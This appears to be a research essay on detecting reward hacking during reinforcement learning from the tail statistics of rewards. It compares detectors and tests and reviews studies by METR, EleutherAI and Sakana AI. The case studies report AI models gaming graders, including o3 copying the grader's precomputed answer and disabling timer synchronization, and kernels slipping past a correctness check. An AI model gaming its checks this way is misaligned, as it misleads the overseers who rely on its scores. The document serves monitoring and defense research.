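Isolated errors don't affect the quantile ratio, but it only responds to hacking when the hack rate is between about 1% and 10%. At lower rates, the exploits lie above both the 90th and 99th percentiles, and at higher rates, both percentiles fall among the exploits. Dividing the raw percentiles without subtracting the median would also make the ratio depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

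Kurtosis falls as the exploit spreads, just as it does in a group of eight. At a hack rate of about 20% it is 3.0, the same as for a normal distribution, so someone who first looked at the log at that point would see nothing wrong.

The mean of the top 1% is the best single statistic in this example because it never goes back down. But it also rises whenever the policy gets better, so it has to be compared with the median.

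The dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. Its statistic is the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the closest single-peaked one. For a distant clump that holds a share ε of the rewards, the gap is about ε/2. With 1,024 rewards and the usual 5% significance level, the clump must therefore hold roughly 3% of the rewards for the test to detect it. The test doesn't distinguish new clumps from old ones, so it would also flag the clean but two-peaked rewards in *Sample, Don't Search*.

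*Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) uses a less familiar measure to find which of several sources produces the largest rewards. The measure is the median of the maxima of all subsets of a fixed size, which is close to taking one of the highest-ranked values. Because the subset size is fixed, the result is comparable between sources with different numbers of samples, unlike the plain maximum. With subsets of 64 rollouts, it would jump to the exploit's reward at a hack rate of about 1.1%, where half of the subsets contain an exploit. This makes it a reasonable compromise between the maximum, which one bad score can move, and the percentile ratio.

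### What practitioners have built

The open-source Python library rlwatch applies two of these measures to live training runs. According to its *Reward hacking proxy* page, rlwatch skips 50 warm-up steps, then uses the reward variance over the next 20 as a fixed baseline. It issues a warning when the variance passes three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times. If it receives the individual rewards, it also runs a dip test on up to 200 of them.

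In the batch above, the variance triples and triggers the warning at a hack rate of about 2%, or 22 rollouts, and the critical alert comes at about 5%. If the exploit scores 5 instead of 10, the warning doesn't come until 9%. The dip test needs about 7% of the rewards to form a clump, because it uses only 200 rewards. So rlwatch would miss the three exploits that are obvious from the maximum reward. Statistically, its variance threshold could be much lower, since the variance of 1,024 normal rewards fluctuates by only about 4% from step to step. The factor of three presumably allows for ordinary changes in spread during training.

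Freezing the baseline solves the majority problem only if the first 70 steps are free of the exploit. If 5% of rollouts already use the exploit when rlwatch sets its baseline, it gives no warning until the hack rate is about 20%.

The variance rule works poorly for 0-or-1 rewards, and the documentation suggests a higher multiplier for them. Their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. If a policy improves from a pass rate of 5% to about 17% without an exploit, the variance triples and triggers a warning. If the pass rate starts between about 9% and 91%, the rule cannot trigger a warning because the variance cannot triple.

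rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* page describes another detector, for exploits that develop slowly. It warns when the average reward moves in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps. According to the documentation, it can't distinguish reward hacking from legitimate learning. It may also rarely fire, because the average of 1,024 rewards is noisy enough that 50 consecutive rises are likely only if the reward climbs by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation per step, or five standard deviations in total.

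There is little evidence that these rules catch reward hacking in practice. The rlwatch release announcement gives two examples, a synthetic training trace and a small GPT-2 run with a badly chosen learning rate. Both show entropy collapse, in which the policy keeps repeating itself, rather than an exploit. The project's extensive test suite only checks that the code does what its developers intended.

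Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) argues more broadly that averages can stay stable while rare failures grow in the tail. It studies agents that call external tools during training, and tracks the 95th percentile of the size of the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities for a token. After tool calls, this percentile grew steadily over training, while in text-only contexts it stayed level or fell. The average loss, reward and entropy showed no corresponding spikes. The report's explanation is that tool outputs lead the policy into situations that are very unlikely under the reference policy, where small changes in the policy produce very large ratios. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

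The experiments were deliberately small and measured the tail of the policy updates, not of the rewards. Microsoft also treats reward hacking as a separate failure. The lesson for a reward alarm is to compute tail statistics separately for different kinds of rollout. Three exploits barely move the 99th percentile of a batch of 1,024, but if all three were among the 100 rollouts that used one tool, the 99th percentile of those 100 would be 10.

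Researchers have tested other kinds of detector more thoroughly, and their methods would suit a tail alarm. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) had three experts label 2,156 cases, chose its thresholds by cross-validation, and held out entire combinations of environment and algorithm for testing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether detectors that read the policy's outputs could identify the step at which hacking began. It used six controlled runs and scored each detector by its distance from a reference step. General-purpose coding agents often detected the hacking but placed its start far too early or too late. Reporting early and late errors separately would be better for a tail alarm, because an early alarm wastes a reader's time while a late one lets the exploit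 spread.

### Robust training can hide the evidence

The same statistics can also protect training from an exploit's high reward, which can turn the advantages of decent rollouts negative. Kim tested how much such errors matter by flipping the signs of randomly chosen advantages. Flipping 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%.

But a method that limits the influence of an extreme reward also makes its own internal statistics less informative about that reward. In the stress test by Li and colleagues, an outlier increased the typical group's scale 27-fold under standard normalization, and an outlier a quarter of the size increased it 6.9-fold. Under their bounded method, the increases were 1.91-fold and 1.88-fold, so the scale was nearly the same for both outliers.

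The conflict can also arise in rlwatch, whose recommendations include capping rewards when its reward-hacking detector fires. If the team caps them at 5 and the monitor receives the capped values, an exploit that would have triggered the variance warning at a hack rate of 2% triggers it only at 9%. The cap makes each exploit less harmful, but a second exploit could spread much further before the warning fires.

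Computing the tail statistics from the logged raw rewards avoids this problem. Li and colleagues also advise keeping independent audits of the reward. The raw log is useful after an alarm too. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend recording every outlier with its cause, because outliers are often the "tip of the iceberg." In one of their examples, a wrongly set instrument produced four bad measurements out of 20, but only one looked unusual. An exploit may likewise produce a few very high scores and many attempts with ordinary scores, which nobody would find without knowing what to look for.

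## How many rollouts the alarm needs

An alarm can react only to rollouts the policy has produced, and at a low hack rate a whole batch may contain no exploits. If it contains a few, their scores may be too close to those of ordinary rollouts to stand out. Measuring a change in the shape of the tail takes far more data than noticing a single high score.

### Whether the batch contains an exploit

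If the policy exploits a flaw in a share p of its rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that n of them include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Hack rate | Chance of an exploit in 1,024 rollouts | Steps for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 290 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 2,900 |

No reward statistic can shorten this wait. A batch without exploits is also weak evidence that the policy has none. At 95% confidence, zero exploits in N rollouts only rule out hack rates above about 3/N, or 0.3% for a single batch. The wait usually does little harm, since training can't directly reinforce a rollout the policy never sampled. But training can still make one exploit more likely by reinforcing a similar one.

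The formula underestimates how many rollouts are needed when the flaw affects only a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a faulty grader and the policy exploits it in a tenth of its attempts. The overall hack rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the second row. But if each batch consists of 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each, the faulty prompt appears in only 1.6% of batches. When it appears, about six of its 64 rollouts exploit the grader. The exploit therefore turns up later than the table suggests, but in a cluster that is easier to notice.

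### Telling a few exploits from noise

Suppose the batch contains ten exploits. Ordinary rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the exploit adds 3 points to a rollout's reward. The mean rises by 0.029, slightly less than its standard error. But about 13 rollouts score above 2.5, compared with about 6 in a clean batch. The count in a clean batch has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the excess is 2.7 standard deviations.

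The maximum works here too. It is about 3.2 in a clean batch, and about four of the ten exploits exceed that. A test on the maximum with a 5% false alarm rate per batch needs a cutoff of 3.9 and would detect the exploits 88% of the time.

The maximum score doesn't reveal the exploit if the exploit always earns exactly 3.0. None of the ten exploiting rollouts beats the usual maximum, but 11 rollouts score 3.0 or more, compared with an average of 1.4 in a clean batch, an excess of 8.5 standard deviations. Counting high scores can therefore reveal an exploit even when no single score stands out, provided the cutoff is in the right place.

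*Higher criticism* is a way to count without choosing the cutoff in advance. The name comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told in a 1976 course. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this comparison into a test that covers all significance levels at once. Applied to rewards, it first converts each one to a p-value, the chance that an ordinary rollout would score at least as high. It then computes

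HC = maximum over α of √n · (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Each α corresponds to a reward cutoff, and the expression measures the excess above that cutoff in standard deviations. For the ten exploits that score exactly 3.0, HC is at least about 8.5.

Donoho and Jin also worked out how small an effect any test could find. They write the share of exploits as n^(−β) and their shift in standard deviations as √(2r · log n). As n grows, there is a sharp *detection boundary*:

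r = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1

Below the boundary, every test fails in the limit, even one that uses the exact share and shift. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without using either value. For every β, the maximum succeeds only where r exceeds the second expression, so it matches higher criticism for the rarest exploits but does worse once the number of exploits in the batch passes the fourth root of n, which is about six in a batch of 1,024.

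| Exploits in 1,024 rollouts | Smallest shift, best possible test | Smallest shift, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

These limits are far too optimistic for a real batch. If ten exploits are shifted by 1.6, the maximum test with a 5% false alarm rate goes off only about 14% of the time. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample size needed near the boundary can become enormous. In one of their calculations, where √n observations are shifted and r is 0.05, the expected excess at the best cutoff is below the typical noise level of HC even with ten billion observations.

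Their simulation shows where higher criticism is useful. They drew a million values and shifted 1,000 of them by 2.04 standard deviations. An effect this weak is easiest to detect well above the shift itself, and in the limit at twice the shift. A shifted value is unlikely to be that large, but an ordinary value is much less likely to be. Above 4.08, the expected counts are about 22 ordinary values and 21 shifted ones, so the excess is 4.4 standard deviations of the ordinary count. The maximum test would detect the shifted values less than half the time.

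However, at 1,024 rollouts per training step, collecting a million would take nearly a thousand steps, and the policy would change a great deal in that time. Within one batch, the theoretical advantage over the maximum is small unless the exploit earns nearly the same reward each time.

### Higher criticism in practice

Higher criticism (HC) is heavy-tailed even when rewards are normal. If the highest reward in a clean batch is unusually high by chance, its tiny p-value makes HC very large. The probability that this alone pushes HC above t is roughly 1/t². To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 steps, the threshold for HC would have to be above 30, and the alarm would miss the ten exploits that score 3.0.

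Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a modified version that leaves out cutoffs with p-values below 1/n. By their approximation, a threshold of about 5.4 then gives one false alarm in 1,000 batches, and the ten exploits would exceed it. But the modified version discards the evidence from the most extreme scores. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, point out that it can't raise an alarm unless the fifth-largest value is quite large. It would usually miss the three exploits that score 10 in the batch from the start, even though they are obvious from the maximum score.

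Li and Fithian also question the assumption that all exploits receive the same bonus. If the bonuses vary and their distribution has a tail at least as heavy as a normal distribution's, the largest bonus provides the strongest evidence. The maximum test then has the same detection boundary as higher criticism whenever fewer than about √n observations are affected. In simulations with 50,000 observations, the two tests had almost the same power in this range. Varying bonuses would fit a flaw that the policy can exploit to different degrees, such as a reward model that gives more points for each extra flattering sentence.

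The maximum is also less sensitive to correlation between observations, while even slight correlation can cause higher criticism to raise many false alarms. Rollouts on one prompt are correlated if the prompt's baseline is wrong. If the baseline is 1 standard deviation too low for a prompt with 64 rollouts, about four rollouts will score above 2.5, compared with an expected 0.4 if the baseline were correct. That one error produces more than half the excess that ten exploits produced in the first example.

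Higher criticism requires knowing the distribution of ordinary rewards, as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes, and for a policy in training this distribution is always an estimate. If the alarm assumes a standard deviation of 1.0 and the true value is 1.1, about 12 ordinary rollouts will score above 2.5 instead of 6, nearly as many as there would be with ten exploits and the correct standard deviation. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes tests that assume only that the distribution is symmetric, so the lower tail can be used to predict the upper one. These tests suit reward models poorly because several of the measured distributions had their long tail on the low side, which would make an enlarged upper tail look normal.

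For a single batch, the maximum reward and the number of rewards above one or two fixed cutoffs probably provide most of the benefit of higher criticism. They are easier to act on because they identify the rollouts someone should read.

### Heavy-tailed ordinary rewards

The detection boundary changes if ordinary rewards have a heavier tail than a normal distribution. Donoho and Jin extended their analysis to the double exponential distribution, whose tail falls like e^(−x), and to some distributions with heavier tails. Higher criticism still reaches the boundary, but the maximum does not reach it at any hack rate. The best cutoff is now at the shift, because ordinary values thin out too slowly beyond it for a higher cutoff to help.

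Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, studied power-law tails, for which higher criticism also fails to reach the detection boundary. Higher criticism counts all values above a cutoff, including ordinary values further out. Suppose an ordinary reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², and ten rollouts in 1,024 use an exploit that earns between 10 and 10.5. About 20 rollouts then score above 10, compared with 10 in a clean batch, an excess of 3 standard deviations. But about 11 rollouts score between 10 and 10.5, compared with about one in a clean batch.

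A *scan test* uses this by counting within intervals. Arias-Castro and Ying prove that it reaches the best boundary possible for any interval count, even when the right interval isn't known in advance. The table below applies the limit theory to ten exploits in 1,024 rollouts. The shifts are in units of each distribution's scale and omit constant factors, so they only indicate how the methods compare.

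| Ordinary rewards | Scan over intervals | Count above a cutoff | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Double exponential | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Power law, 1/x² | 2.2 | 3.2 | 32 |

With the power law, the maximum of a clean batch is already around 32, so an exploit has to score about that high to raise the maximum.

A scan needs a correction for the number of intervals it tests. A batch of 1,024 rewards has about 520,000, one for each pair of rewards. In the example, the chance of finding so many rewards in one interval chosen beforehand is below one in ten million, so the result would still be significant at the 5% level after correcting for all the intervals. In simulations with 30,000 observations, scans performed better than counts above a cutoff when the tails were very heavy, but worse when they were lighter. Both methods needed larger shifts than the theory predicts.

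Most reward models measured so far have light tails, and according to this theory a scan gains little in that case. But the theory assumes that exploit scores vary as much as ordinary rollout scores. If an exploit earns the same reward each time, its scores are much more concentrated, and counting rollouts within an interval should help even with light tails.

### Measuring a change in the tail index

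An alarm could also track the tail index ξ from a generalized Pareto fit and go off when it rises. This takes much more data than spotting extreme scores. Zhou uses a standard result for the maximum likelihood fit. With n exceedances, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about

(1 + ξ) / √n

A batch of 1,024 has 51 exceedances above the 95th percentile. If the true ξ is near 0, the standard error is then 0.14, and 0.20 for the difference between two batches. To detect a difference Δ between two conditions with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each condition needs at least

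n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per condition | Steps of 1,024 rollouts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 123 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 8 |

Detecting a rise of 0.10 therefore takes 31 steps of clean data and another 31 after the change. With a very large clean sample, about 15 steps after the change are enough. The policy keeps changing over these steps, so the fit describes a mixture of policies. Even without an exploit, that mixture can have a heavier tail than any single policy in it.

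With a single batch on each side, a rise in the index must be at least about 0.55 to be detectable at this power. An exploit can cause a rise that large. In the earlier example, five rollouts that scored 30 among exponential rewards raised the fitted index from 0 to around 0.9. But the maximum reward shows an exploit like that immediately. The index could add information when the tail changes subtly, but it needs dozens of steps to detect such a change.

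Zhou shows that a small sample can easily mislead. Zhou tested whether ξ can distinguish language models whose outputs have the same average toxicity, both overall and in their worst tenth. The rules were fixed before the main runs. The two models had to match on both averages and have enough exceedances, and both fits had to pass the goodness-of-fit and stability checks described earlier. A difference in ξ then counted only if it was larger than 0.10 and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

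In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the input of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The tail index of the toxicity scores rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. But each condition had only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the 0.28 difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

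Even those two values were an artifact of the scores' upper limit of 1. The conversion to log-odds described earlier removed that limit. Near it, very different texts get almost the same score. A violent threat, a rant about a football club and a quoted argument on a bus scored within 0.003 of each other. For one model, 14% of the scores in the top percentile were above 0.9. A judge that scores rollouts between 0 and 1 could distort the tail index in the same way during a training run.

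After the conversion, Zhou compared six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. In one of the 30 comparisons, Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model appeared to differ at the 97th percentile, by 0.139 with non-overlapping confidence intervals. But Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds, and the difference failed the stability check. Someone who had tried several thresholds and published only the best result would have mistaken noise for a real difference. An alarm that refits the tail at every step, perhaps with several thresholds, creates many more chances for this mistake.

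The Pareto fit also failed for a second scorer, but for a different reason. Zhou measured how improbable each completion was according to a language model, a score with no upper limit, and the curve fitted none of the five conditions. The highest scores came from code fragments, boilerplate and stray end markers, so the tail mixed several kinds of text. A cluster of exploits would probably make the fit fail in the same way, so a failed fit might be a symptom of reward hacking, but harmless oddities in the text can also cause it.

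No pair passed all the checks. Only one pair matched on both averages, and its difference in ξ of 0.095 was just below the minimum of 0.10. Zhou concludes that ξ added no information beyond the mean and the average of the worst tenth in this setting. But the checks are strict. On synthetic data with about 1,500 exceedances, a true difference of 0.10 passed only about 46% of the time, and a difference had to be about 0.15 to pass 80% of the time. The checks have also never confirmed a real difference between language models. The study is good evidence that small samples produce false discoveries, but weaker evidence about whether a real exploit would change ξ.

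### False alarms over a whole run

One ordinary rollout in 100,000 passes the earlier threshold, so a run of 1,000 steps produces about ten false alarms. Testing each batch at the usual 5% level would produce 50.

Ten false alarms are tolerable if someone only has to read ten transcripts, but not if each alarm stops the run. For a 95% chance of no false alarms in the whole run, an ordinary rollout must have at most about a 1 in 20 million chance of passing the threshold. With normal rewards, this raises the threshold from 4.3 to 5.3 standard deviations, which hardly matters for an exploit that scores 10. The increase is much larger when the tail is heavy. With the generalized Pareto fit from the earlier example, the threshold rises from u + 4.3 to u + 6.9 if ξ is 0, but from u + 11.2 to u + 37 if ξ is 0.2.

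Another option is to lower the threshold and require several exceedances in one step. If ordinary rollouts pass the threshold once in 10,000 times, a run of 1,000 steps of 1,000 rollouts each has about 100 exceedances. But only about five steps contain two or more, and the chance that any step contains three is about 15%. This assumes the rollouts are independent, and a badly calibrated prompt can easily produce three exceedances at once. Requiring three also delays the alarm, since a batch typically doesn't contain three exploits until the hack rate reaches 0.3%.

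### Detection delay and the spread of an exploit

Whether a delay matters depends on how fast training amplifies the exploit. As a rough model, suppose the odds of an exploiting rollout are 1 in 10,000 when the first one appears, and then double at regular intervals. The table shows how many steps pass before the hack rate reaches the levels at which the earlier statistics reacted to exploits scoring 10.

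| Level reached | Odds double every 2 steps | Odds double every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum: first exploit | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the top 1% nearly doubles: 0.3% | 10 | 49 |
| rlwatch variance warning: 2% | 15 | 77 |
| Dip test on the full batch: 3% | 17 | 83 |
| Half of all rollouts | 27 | 133 |

In the fast case, collecting 31 steps of data for the tail index would take too long, because most rollouts would already use the exploit by then. In the slow case, the hack rate would still be below 0.1% after 31 steps, so the exploit might have had little effect on the fit. The maximum has a large advantage in both cases, but only if the exploit scores well above ordinary rollouts.

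Real runs with the same set-up start hacking at different times. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore judges methods by the share of runs that end up hacking, across several random seeds. It counts a policy as reward hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones, or once accuracy falls below half that of the base model. The base model solved roughly 12% of the problems, so the first criterion might not be met until the hack rate passes 12%. In the table's model, the odds would have doubled ten times by then, so an alarm that is early by this standard can still come long after the first exploiting rollout.

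Monitors that read transcripts have sampling limits as well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, two of the monitors received three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The hack rate must reach about 21% before three random examples have an even chance of including an exploit. In a run of 800 steps, the sampled steps would also be about 50 steps apart. A tail statistic can check the score of every rollout with almost no compute, so it could help choose which transcripts such a monitor reads.

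### Estimating exploits that are still rare

Another approach is to provoke the exploit deliberately and work out how likely it would have been without provocation. The research group EleutherAI tried this with *importance sampling*. The method starts the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, lets the model continue, and checks whether it exploits the flaw. Each exploit then counts in proportion to how likely the model was to write those opening words itself:

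estimate = average of [1 if exploit, otherwise 0] × p(opening) / q(opening)

Here p is the probability of the opening under the model being tested, and q is its probability under the source of the openings. If the model writes an opening once in a million rollouts and then exploits the flaw half the time, that opening accounts for one exploit per two million rollouts. The method can estimate this rate from a few hundred samples.

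The openings have to resemble text the model would write, or p becomes extremely small. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploiting solutions without reasoning, then had the copy generate reasoning and used the first words as openings. At the start of training, five-word openings from this copy had a typical probability of about one in seven million under the original model, and 4.1% of them led to exploits. Openings that a Claude model wrote on request were hundreds of thousands of times less probable and led to exploits 0.5% of the time.

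The experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, and coding problems with deliberately flawed graders and hints about the flaws. To save computation, the team fine-tuned the model on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning. The team then measured how often the model used exploits that were not in the training examples.

| Training checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
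|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates of the exploit rate were too low by factors of several hundred to about 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose, and by checkpoint 76 the estimate was impossibly high. The measured rates are also imprecise when exploits are rare, since about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint produced only two exploits.

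EleutherAI found that the estimates were low because all the openings led the model to think about exploiting the grader from the start, while most early exploits happened without such thoughts. The share of exploiting rollouts with no word like "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning fell from 62.5% at checkpoint 15 to 17% at checkpoint 44. Early exploits looked like accidents, and deliberate ones came later. An alarm based on scores doesn't depend on the reasoning, so it could catch an accidental exploit as easily as a deliberate one if the reward is high enough.

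The trend of the estimates was much more useful than their level. The team used the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a hack rate of 10%. It scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a type that exceeded 10% was ranked above one that did not. The AUC was 0.90 with the earliest cutoff and 1.00 with the next, while openings written by the Claude model did no better than guessing.

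EleutherAI warns that this task was too easy. There were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had not been trained on exploits. Importance sampling also needs examples of the exploits it looks for, so it could miss a flaw that nobody has thought of. Tail statistics of the reward don't need such examples, so a tail alarm for unknown flaws could work well alongside importance sampling for known ones.

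### Forecasting from the most vulnerable prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to predict behavior that a small test doesn't show. A prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if every answer in the test was harmless. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability* P, and forecast how large it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

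The method converts each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log P). Using the ten highest scores in the test, it fits a straight line relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, then extends the line to make the forecast. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a P of at least 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 has a P of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a P of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 100,000 reaches about 0.002.

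Forecasts from a line fitted to ten points are imprecise. In this example, a 30% error in the slope, about what one would expect from ten observations, could put the last forecast anywhere between 0.0004 and 0.008.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts and 10,000 to 90,000 to check them. They compared it with a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of just the extremes. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

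| Forecast | Error, ten highest scores | Error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a high probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous because they create false confidence. The results favor modeling the tail directly over extrapolating from ordinary cases, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50.

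Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single computation per prompt. A smaller test sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and looked for a telltale keyword. Its average error was 0.17, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. In another test, on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as power-seeking, the error was 0.06. It rose to 0.19 when no test prompt had yet made the model prefer the bad answer, which is when a forecast is useful.

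For a training run, the prompts would be the training problems, and P would be the chance that the policy exploits the flaw in a given problem. The chance of at least one exploit in a batch is then

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) ⋯ (1 − Pₙ)

which extends the formula at the start of this section to problems that are not equally vulnerable. The forecast could indicate how many more problems the run can go through before an exploit becomes likely. But a group of 64 rollouts cannot show a nonzero P below 1/64, so the program would have to compute the probability of known exploiting answers or sample far more often.

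Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real time to measure how close a model is to some unwanted behavior. Their experiments kept the model fixed and drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution. Training, however, changes a policy at every step in the direction of higher reward, so a forecast made before an exploit appears could quickly become too low once training begins to reinforce the exploit.

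## Exploits that showed up as extreme scores

The exploits in the examples so far scored 10 or 30 by assumption. In published cases, some real exploits scored at least 50 times as high as ordinary solutions. Most of those involve programs scored by speed. A speedup has no fixed upper limit, and a program that skips the work can appear almost infinitely fast. An extreme score is an early warning only if someone notices it while the optimization is still running.

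### METR's search for impossibly high scores

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to using a tail alarm in practice. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes how staff looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they picked out runs with anomalously high scores and read them by hand.

One task was to write a fast GPU program. The code o3 wrote searched the running Python process for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronization that the timer relied on, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

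The search found reward hacking in three families of tasks. METR then read every o3 run in those families and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed. A failed exploit earns an ordinary or low score, so upper-tail statistics can't detect it. But a reader who finds one successful exploit through its high score can use it to decide which tasks to search for the others.

METR also compared the score rule with a monitor, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short prompt to look for cheating in transcripts. The comparison used RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and left out the extra reading of lower-scoring runs.

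| Confirmed reward hacks | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Score rule found it | 2 | 1 |
| Score rule missed it | 2 | unknown |

The score rule found three of the five known hacks and the monitor found four, with two found by both. Ecologists use overlapping counts like these to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two methods miss hacks independently, the total is about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which includes one that both missed. With numbers this small, the estimate is barely more than a guess. It is probably also too low, since either method would struggle to find an attempt that failed and was well hidden. METR warns that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of reward hacking.

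Both methods had a very high false-positive rate (METR gives no figure), so METR used them only to choose runs for people to read. In a task called Restricted MLM, which allows only a few PyTorch operations, many runs used forbidden operations and often scored very high. Even after reading them, METR could not tell whether the models were cheating or had forgotten the rule, and it left the task out of its results.

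The score rule didn't work on HCAST, METR's larger set of tasks. Many of those tasks have a binary score and all scores are capped at 1, so a successful cheat gets the same score as a correct solution. METR relied on the monitor there and found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. One possible reason METR gives is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

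At that rate, a score from a successful exploit might not stand out from o3's other scores, because those could come from exploits too. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried to cheat in every run. The comparison therefore needs a baseline from outside o3's runs, such as the scores of the people who tried METR's tasks while the tasks were being designed.

### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes fast GPU code. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how language models rewrite operations from the PyTorch library as CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia GPUs. An evolutionary search then prompts the models with earlier kernels that passed a correctness check to get faster ones. The search does not train the models, but it selects for high scores much as training would.

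The score is the speedup over PyTorch on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 operations and networks. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, and its median speedup on those tasks was 1.52x. The paper claimed speedups of 50x or more for a few operations.

Those few stand out even in the paper's summary statistics. The table covers the best kernel for each task before the evolutionary search. The last column is calculated from the other three. It assumes that the speedups are log-normal and estimates the standard deviation of their logarithms from the gap between the median and the 75th percentile.

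| KernelBench level | Median | 75th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, standard deviations above median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 0.97 | 1.16 | 39.6 | 14.0 |
| 2: short sequences of operations | 1.05 | 1.31 | 112.5 | 14.2 |
| 3: whole networks | 1.01 | 1.42 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

With 40 kernels at Level 3, a maximum of 2.2 standard deviations is about what chance would produce. The maxima at the other two levels are far too high to be chance, so even a crude robust check would have flagged them for inspection.

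Outsiders checked the results within days of the announcement. One of them found that a kernel Sakana had billed as 150 times faster than PyTorch was actually three times slower. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user called main_horse with helping to identify the cause, a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Over those days, Sakana began to describe the problem as more serious. The paper says the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases". In a later statement, which Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company changed this to "a number of cases" and added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized and promised to revise the paper.

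According to Halfacree's original article, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The paper also reports a sanity check of the top kernels for accuracy and exploitative code. People had therefore inspected the extreme scores and accepted them, and a tail alarm would only have led them to recheck the same kernels.

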